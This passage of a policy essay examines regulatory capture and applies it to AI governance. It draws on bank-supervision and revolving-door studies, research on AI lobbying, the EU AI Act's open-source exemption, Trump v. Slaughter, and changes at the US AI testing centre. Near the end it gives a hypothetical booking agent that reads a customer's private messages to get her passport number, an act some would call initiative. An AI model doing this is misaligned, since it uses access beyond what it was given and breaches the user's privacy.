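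*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal supervision of the same American banks from 1996 to 2010, so differences between banks cannot explain its results. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many American banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The law fixes the order, so the bank cannot choose its examiner. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

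Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in the sample. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

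Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal examiners. Each extra quarter of federal oversight changed these measures by about 3% to 5% of a standard deviation. Lending did not grow more slowly, which is evidence against the idea that federal examiners were restricting credit. Banks had begun to tidy up their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, so the true difference between the examiners may be larger than the measured one.

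Lenient state ratings were associated with later trouble. If the gap between a bank's harsher federal ratings and its state ratings was one standard deviation wider than usual, the bank was 40% more likely to be put on the list of problem banks. Agarwal and colleagues are careful about this result because lenient examiners were not randomly assigned to states. In the version they published in 2014, they said only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

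They then asked why state examiners were softer and considered three explanations:

| Explanation | What they compared across states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | Unemployment and house prices | The gap grew by about 50% when unemployment rose by one standard deviation, and by about 20% when house price growth fell by one |
| Lack of resources | Training budgets, experience and examiners' later careers | States that spent less on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were softer |
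| Corruption or capture | Convictions of officials, integrity rankings and moves into finance | No support: softer states had *fewer* examiners moving into finance |

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence does not show that the state examiners were captured, although they were lenient and banks benefited. The data do not record what any bank did to influence an examiner. The strongest explanation for the leniency is that state officials wanted to protect local jobs in a recession, which is a kind of public interest, though a narrower one than the stability of the country's banks.

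The evidence does not rule capture out either. Agarwal and colleagues used CVs from a networking website to measure the share of examiners who moved into finance. They treated a state's share as a sign both that it had able examiners and that examiners might be doing favours for future employers. If both were true, the two effects would pull in opposite directions and could hide each other. Their finding that state examiners were especially soft on large banks fits capture, because large banks pay the state higher fees, but it fits concern for jobs or difficulty in understanding a complicated business equally well. In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states, but a year later they found no support for that explanation.

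The design also measures only the difference between two regulators, a limit that more data would not remove. If banks had captured state and federal examiners equally, the study would have detected no capture. The study's banks already had one of the two best ratings, and most were small, so it is weak evidence about how examiners treat a very large firm that they fear to upset, which is the relevant case for AI.

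### Officials who leave for the industry

Many officials later work for the companies they regulated, or for the law firms that defend them. This "revolving door" could affect their work in two opposite ways. An official who hopes for a job may go easy on a possible employer. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense whom Laffont and Tirole quote, warned that an officer who controlled military contractors too firmly might damage his chances of a second career with them. An official may instead be tough to impress future employers, because a bank or law firm that wants help with difficult regulators has good reason to hire the most formidable one it has met.

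*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Those patents also tended to be of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. This suggests that the examiners were approving weak applications, and not merely recognising good ones from firms they knew.

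Ed deHaan and three colleagues found mostly the reverse in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend such cases had, on the whole, been more aggressive while in government, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. Three of the researchers behind the bank study also reported in 2014 that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they got those jobs in return for favours.

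The results may differ because of how much of an official's work an employer can see. A trial lawyer wins or loses in public, and a law firm hires her for her ability to fight. A patent examiner makes hundreds of decisions that few outsiders will check, so toughness does little for his reputation and a favour is unlikely to get him into trouble. If this is right, the revolving door is most dangerous where officials make decisions out of sight. Private testing of AI models under confidential agreements would be more like patent examination than trial work.

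It is also hard to tell from these studies whether a company corrupted an official or hired one who already agreed with it. Researchers can reduce this doubt by checking whether officials become more lenient when a company is recruiting, or whether their decisions were bad ones, but they can seldom show what the company intended. That requires drafts of a rule from before and after the industry saw them, records of meetings, and testimony from people who were there, none of which is included in data on ratings or careers.

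## Evidence of capture in AI policy

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture requires an account of the public interest that an opponent could dispute, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest, and evidence that industry action plausibly caused the shift. AI policy researchers have gathered much evidence about how companies try to influence policy. They know less about whether the companies succeed, and very little about whether the public ends up worse off.

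### Interviews with policy experts

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. Each expert looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered for AI.

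Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with documents, the tactic that worries Wendy Wagner. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss. For instance, a developer might get policymakers talking about the text and images its model produces so that they pay less attention to police or military uses. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more of them, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

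Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy at that point. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. Between them they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes it harder to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The interviews are evidence of what well-placed people saw as attempts at influence. Wei and colleagues did not test whether any attempt changed a policy, and showing interviewees a list probably encouraged them to mention items on it. Leaving out company employees removed one source of bias, but it also excluded the people who would know most about what the companies intended.

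### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, private meetings, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. Seven experts drew up the list from earlier research and from weekly discussions of news reports over more than ten months. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification for weaker rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

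Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection that the experts had chosen for being about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, wrongly describes all 100 as coming from around these events. The difference matters because how often a researcher finds each mechanism evidently depends on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively.

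Two researchers labelled each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult material, but it means another team could have arrived at a total very different from 249.

Several of the mechanisms would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. One is "government adopting industry framing", which covers an official who repeats the industry's arguments. A minister who says that the AI Act costs too much may have heard this from a lobbyist or concluded it independently. Another is disregard for existing laws, such as copyright and privacy law. A company that breaks these laws has captured the regulator only if it also got the regulator not to enforce them.

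Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still say policymakers should treat it as an emergency, which is more than a count of reported tactics can support. Their work is more useful as a list of leads. For example, they found ten reports of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, the official still owned part of a company while in office. An investigator could check each of those cases against the decisions the official made.

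### What companies tell American agencies

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used public comments to study who supplies regulators with evidence. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct when checked against comments labelled by hand.

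Individual businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other type of commenter. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let industry capture regulators through better information. They also note that companies calling for "evidence-based" policy supply rather little evidence when an agency asks for it.

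This is a useful check on a popular theory, but it is weaker than it looks because Wagner's argument was about volume, and comparing comments of the same length leaves volume out. A company that overwhelms an agency by sending longer comments than anyone else could still appear in these results as a light user of evidence. Businesses may also leave the formal work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses and government documents more than twice as often. A developer can also describe its own unpublished test results, probably the information an agency most needs, without citing anything.

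Some organisations mostly cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues suggest studying it further.

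The comments show attempts to influence officials, but Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the attempts succeeded, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation. The earlier research they cite on other federal rules is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups when rejecting them, probably to protect themselves in court. A company's name in the explanation of a final rule is therefore poor evidence that it got what it wanted.

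### Money, meetings and jobs

Lobbying on AI grew quickly once chatbots became popular. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

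Neither figure shows what the companies asked for or whether they got it. An official writing rules for a handful of developers has to meet them often, even if she intends to refuse most of their requests. The comparison with other groups is more revealing. If three out of four meetings are with industry, officials may come to see its concerns as normal and everyone else's as special pleading, even if no company has misled them.

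Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk's companies also make cars and rockets, so not all of that money should be counted as spending on AI policy. The super PACs that AI investors and executives began to set up in 2025 are more clearly aimed at AI policy. Super PACs are campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. The backers of these ones include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and they have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

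In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz said publicly that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a statement can influence legislators before the firm has spent anything, and it puts pressure on Congress, which Laffont and Tirole's model assumes is on the public's side.

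The best-known European case of a move from government to industry is that of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements. In Washington, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but the company might have got it anyway because it is one of the world's largest investors in AI.

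Several investors have moved from venture capital into government. David Sacks of Craft Ventures became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on both subjects while keeping some related investments, and he has denied having a conflict of interest. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor left the same firm to run the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service. The two advisory roles matter more here because an adviser on AI policy can directly affect the value of AI companies. Kupor's office does not regulate AI, though it influences whom the agencies that do can hire.

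A waiver means that officials knew about a financial interest and allowed it. It does not show that the interest was harmless, and a background in investment does not show that someone gave bad advice. AI investors who entered government had often believed long beforehand that AI needed little regulation, and Trump may have chosen them because he agreed.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Two did not think it was a major issue. Another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry and most would accept a job there after leaving government. One predicted that movement between government and AI companies could approach the scale seen in the defence industry once AI rules were in force, because a single interpretation of those rules might decide whether a company survived.

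### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse leading AI developers of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which would be entry-barrier capture. Critics also accuse developers of talking about safety or innovation to avoid binding rules altogether, which would be corrosive capture.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, uses the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain the first accusation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they increased illegal sales. The institute casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists. The theory does not require anybody to be insincere about safety. That makes it more plausible than a conspiracy but also hard to test, because a sincere campaigner and a company that wants to keep out rivals may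 ask for the same licensing rules.

Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: it changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they do not show whether companies will push for regulation or against it. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to design a rule that hurts competitors, or to convince officials that no rule would work.

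There is little evidence that developers have tried to build barriers to entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons, notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It treats outsiders, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, as the greater risk, because they could use a regulator to protect their own jobs from AI. Only three of Wei and colleagues' experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One said barriers made little sense when the cost of training a model, which might be a billion dollars, already kept small rivals out. Another said developers had not yet made enough money to have a market worth protecting. That was a fair point in early 2024 but is much weaker now that the leading developers have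 large businesses to defend.

A weaker version of the first accusation is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them nothing extra, while their competitors would have to spend money to catch up. If the required practices are good ones, the public benefits too.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the case for the second accusation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks got round copyright law, between using technology to avoid an existing law and using it to change a future one. They discuss synthetic data, which a model generates and developers can use to train other models, as an example of avoidance. A developer might argue that privacy law does not apply to this data because it describes no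 real person, even if the model that generated it learned from personal information.

Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers say these tests are rigorous enough for a company to rely on when it decides what safeguards a model needs, but that the science of testing is too young to support firm laws. In 2024, when California was considering a bill on the safety of large models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the science was in its infancy and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government the year before. Yew and Judge argue that the two claims together favour voluntary commitments, because developers treat the tests as good enough to justify trusting companies but never good enough to justify a law.

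Both claims can be true. A test may be reliable enough for a company's engineers, who can change it next month, and still be a bad thing to write into a statute. In his letter, Amodei also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, which one would not expect from someone who simply wanted to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge accept that the technologies they discuss may work as advertised. They use public statements and the structure of the law to show how safety measures *can* help a company avoid regulation, but they do not measure how often this happens or whether legislators were persuaded.

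The innovation argument has become more influential since then. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules, describes a complete reversal of federal policy in the United States and growing reluctance to regulate in the EU. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests instead that many policymakers have given up safeguards because they fear a rival country will dominate AI, and he considers this a serious mistake. If he is right, some deregulation results from officials' own bad judgment rather than capture. The two explanations can overlap, because Wei and colleagues' experts said that companies regularly warn policymakers about losing a race with China. An official's fear of China would be evidence of capture only if the companies had deliberately created or increased it.

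Both accusations may be true of different companies, since a firm with the most advanced model and a firm that gives its models away have different interests. They may also be true of one company at different times. Wei and colleagues found reports that many companies supported regulation in public but supported it much less in private. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies that complain about capture, because a company can fight safety rules by accusing the rivals who support them of selfish motives.

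### Testing one case: open-source AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with some exceptions. Yew and Judge note that Google, commenting on an early draft, had said the law should make clear that open-source software was "out of scope" because such software was critically important to innovation. Public records of a request and its result are unlikely to be much better than this, so the case is a fair test of what such records can prove.

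| What a critic must show | Established | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A public interest that an opponent could dispute | The Act's stated purpose: a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, together with wider use of trustworthy AI | An agreed way to weigh protection against wider use when they conflict |
| A shift away from that interest and towards the industry's | An exemption of the kind that Google requested | Evidence that the exemption does more harm than good |
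| Industry action and intent that plausibly caused the shift | Google's written request, and lobbying for Mistral | Drafts, records of meetings or testimony that connect the lobbying to the final text |

The second row is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. The exemption does not apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to practices that it bans, or to systems such as chatbots that must tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes most of its duties on these systems, so the exemption mainly covers systems that already had few duties. Google asked for the law to exclude open-source software and got a much narrower exemption. One could equally cite the episode as a case of legislators resisting a company.

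A separate provision probably matters more. It exempts developers who release general-purpose models openly from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless a model poses systemic risk. Mistral released open models and had a former minister lobbying for it, so it had both a strong interest in the exemption and good access. But university researchers and volunteer programmers also publish open models and would also have struggled with the paperwork. Legislators could have created the exemption for them, and Mistral would still have benefited.

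On this evidence, companies tried to influence the law and got part of what they wanted. The case for capture would be much stronger if officials had removed stricter duties from a draft after meeting the companies, against the advice of their own experts. It would also need evidence that the missing documentation had left somebody less safe. Researchers could find such evidence, because the EU keeps drafts and records many of its meetings, but they would have to look for it one provision at a time.

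### Expertise and the overuse of "capture"

Companies can reply that regulators need to talk to them because they built the models, have the test results, and know which safeguards failed. Rules that officials write without this knowledge may be expensive and useless. Wei and colleagues accept most of this, and describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

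Useful information and self-interested advice usually come together. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They knew the subject well, and their testimony mixed real help with points that suited the company. Legislators could not easily separate the two, and would have lost the help if they had refused to listen. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with non-industry funding. The public comments give some reason to think this could work, since universities and civil society groups already supply regulators with plenty of research. But these groups cannot supply a developer's internal test results, which an agency can get only if the developer agrees to share them or the law requires it to.

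False accusations of capture can also do damage. Wei and colleagues warn that calling a policy captured while legislators are still debating it can be confusing or counterproductive. If officials expect the accusation whenever they agree with a company, honest officials may avoid useful conversations with developers, and it becomes easier for dishonest ones to dismiss a well-founded charge as routine abuse.

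Critics can accuse an agency of capture whatever it decides about testing. If it requires expensive tests, they can say that large developers have shut out their rivals. If it drops the tests, they can say that developers have escaped regulation, and if it requires moderate tests, that developers have written their existing practices into law. To make the charge testable, a critic should say before the decision which rule would serve the public and why. If the agency adopts that rule, the critic should acknowledge that it serves the public, even if the developers like it.

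## Independence from companies and from governments

The usual remedy for capture is to make the regulator independent. Most people who ask for this mean independence from companies, but a regulator also needs protection from the politicians in office, who may want it to pursue a company they dislike or keep quiet about a danger. A regulator can be well protected from one of these groups while remaining badly exposed to the other.

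### Five kinds of pressure

| Dimension | Pressure from companies | Pressure from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | A developer lobbies for a friendly head or offers the present one a job | A minister picks a loyalist or dismisses someone over an unwelcome finding |
| Budget | Companies threaten to stop paying fees or grants | Politicians cut the money |
| Staffing | Companies hire the experts away at much higher pay | Ministers move or dismiss specialists |
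| Access to information | Developers choose what to show | Officials keep evidence secret or fail to enforce a law on disclosure |
| Right to publish | A testing agreement lets the developer hold results back | Officials stop a report |

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is much more independent of governments than of companies. No minister appoints its staff, and it publishes its findings. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and that it gets computing credits from developers it works with. In May 2026, CAISI, which also tests models only by agreement, was describing itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

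A regulator often has to rely on politicians for protection from companies. If taxes replace company fees, legislators can cut its budget. If it needs the power to demand documents, a legislature has to grant that power and ministers have to support its use when a company refuses. If it can't hire from industry, it has to rely on government salaries to attract staff, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new PhDs in the field go straight to private employers. Conversely, a regulator funded by fees can survive a hostile budget committee but has to worry about losing the companies that pay them. One that gets its information by agreement doesn't need a minister's help but has to stay on good terms with developers.

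Some protections guard a regulator's independence from both companies and governments. If a law requires the regulator to publish its test results on fixed dates, neither a developer nor a minister can easily suppress them.

### Trump v. Slaughter

American legislators usually protected a regulator from the President by putting several commissioners in charge, giving them long, overlapping terms, and letting the President dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of the protection against dismissal in *Trump, President of the United States, et al. v. Slaughter* (2026).

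The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. By law, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the law. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement while it considered the case, then ruled against her by six votes to three.

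Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. Officials who carry out the law use the President's power, so the President has to be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, Roberts argued, voters would not know whom to blame when officials use that power badly. He thought the FTC plainly carries out the law, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in federal court.

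In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had unanimously upheld the same protection for the same agency. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving a cause. The justices ruled against Roosevelt because they considered the FTC's duties "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. Roberts called this an "almost fictional view" of the agency, and the Court overruled the decision. He kept the part that lets Congress protect the members of a body that exercises no executive power.

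Roberts also left the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, outside the ruling because it may belong to the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court held by five votes to four that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The justices did not say what counts as cause, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out, so nobody knows how strong that protection is.

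Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She accepted that officials should answer to the President but thought the Constitution also values stability and impartiality, and that Congress and the President should decide how to balance these values. Presidents already had other means of influence, such as choosing the FTC's chair and shaping its budget. She also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Reserving seats for the minority party and setting seven-year terms achieve little if the President can fire commissioners whenever he likes. When Sotomayor wrote, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

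Roberts is right that protecting an agency from the President does not take it out of politics. He quoted an earlier opinion that such agencies often become more subservient to Congress instead. But Neil Gorsuch, one of the justices who agreed with him, saw a danger in the result for companies that fall out with the White House. Such a company might survive an investigation by one agency, but he doubted that it could survive several acting together. An AI developer would be very exposed because it may need export licences, merger approval and government contracts in the same year.

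The ruling makes little direct difference to CAISI or the export bureau, because both already answered to the Commerce Secretary. It matters much more for any new federal AI regulator. If Congress creates a commission that licenses models or fines developers, the President could almost certainly dismiss its members for any reason, including that he dislikes their findings. Congress could hardly rely on the exception for the Fed. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, notes in The Korea Times that AI has no long tradition of independent oversight to appeal to.

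Technical staff may lose protection too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority made no exception for the rules that protect civil servants, though older precedents still do. Separately, a personnel policy completed in February 2026 lets the administration remove those protections from about 50,000 career staff in posts that influence policy. Opponents are challenging it in court. Mukunda warns that if the policy survives and covers model testers, a tester could be fired for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

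*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes ways Congress can still limit a president's control of an agency. Congress can require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a majority so large that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. These rules make it harder for a president to use an agency against his enemies. But a president who wants the agency to do nothing can still fire enough commissioners to leave it unable to act, and for an AI regulator, inaction may be the greater danger.

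An advisory body might avoid the ruling. Roberts noted that investigating and informing can count as helping Congress, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it. Congress could therefore probably create a testing body with protected leaders, as long as the body only measured and reported. Getting access to the models would be harder, because ordering a private company to provide them looks much more like executive power.

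### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI changed a great deal in 2026, and this required no change in the law. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the same month and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed that he had left but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Arvind Raman, who runs the office that oversees the centre, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

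The evidence about whom the centre now answers to is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources. On 12 October the news site The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre, which would be around the time it changed directors. On 8 November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

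These accounts support each other, but they may share sources, and a plan to transfer three people is different from an informal request. Neither includes a claim that the White House changed a test result. The centre had stopped publishing at least two months before the first report, so the evidence does not show that the new arrangement caused it to stop.

There is a decent case for the move. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and a warning about a dangerous model is useless if it doesn't reach someone who can act on it in time. Some people also hope that being closer to Trump will bring the centre more prominence and money. Its $10 million budget has not grown for three years. In July Kratsios told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director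 tells lawmakers* reported. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Congress sets the centre's budget and can raise it without moving anyone to the White House. A House bill would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The centre could also brief the President and keep publishing. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. If that happened, the industry would have captured the centre through political control, and outsiders would have no way to find out while the centre publishes nothing.

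### The EU AI Office, UK AISI and the UN panel

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter independence requirement for national enforcers than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the Act does not make it independent of the commissioners in charge. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office some protection from pressure by member states. But the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so commissioners may want to treat a French or American developer leniently for reasons unrelated to safety.

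UK AISI's parent department, which controls its funding and remit, also tries to attract AI investment. Publishing regularly gives the institute some protection, because researchers would notice if it stopped. But CAISI did not resume publishing reports after Congress noticed that it had stopped.

The United Nations has tried to set up a more independent source of advice. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General shortlists candidates and member states appoint the members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown that it is independent of either companies or states.

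The panel names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and its report includes no declarations of members' financial interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel warns that developers do much of their own safety testing, but it also relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They are not complete outsiders, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

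The AI panel could easily publish the missing declarations, and it has no good reason not to. Its relationship with governments is harder to fix. Governments approve the main summary of the UN's climate panel line by line, and Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether they will have similar control over the AI panel's reports. The AI panel's secretariat also sits in a UN office that has its own policy aims. A biased report does less immediate harm than a biased licensing decision, because the panel cannot order anyone to do anything. But countries that cannot afford to test models themselves may have little besides its reports to rely on.

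Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives more attention to catastrophic risks from advanced models than to harm from existing systems. That dispute is partly about which harms matter most, so disclosing interests would not settle it.

### Can measurement be kept out of politics?

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman suggests giving up on independent regulators and protecting fact-finding instead. Technical bodies would measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, while elected and accountable institutions would decide how safe the systems must be and what happens to a developer that falls short. He would build the technical side around CAISSI, with competing private testers reporting to it. Freedman has a stake in this proposal because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private testers of this kind.

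Measurement and decision can be separated up to a point. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and that a test separates them imperfectly from the rest:

| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 |

The strict mark catches three more dangerous models and blocks 16 more safe ones. It is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 5.3 times (16 ÷ 3) as bad as blocking a safe one. Testers can work out the numbers in the table, but they cannot determine by testing whether missing a dangerous model is that much worse.

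The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that all scientists face this problem, because how much evidence they should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid it by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to accept. Freedman's plan is most convincing if it follows Jeffrey's model, with testers reporting a score and its margin of error, and Congress or another accountable body setting the pass mark.

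Even then, testers have to decide how many weeks to spend trying to make a model misbehave before they report that it will not. They also have to decide what counts as misbehaving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that looks only at the booking will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way. If the agent read the customer's private messages to find her passport number, some people would call that a failure and others would call it initiative. A legislature cannot settle thousands of such details in advance, so testers will have to decide many of them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case, Gorsuch suggested that one reason agencies of neutral experts never worked as their supporters had hoped is that making policy nearly always means trading one value against another.

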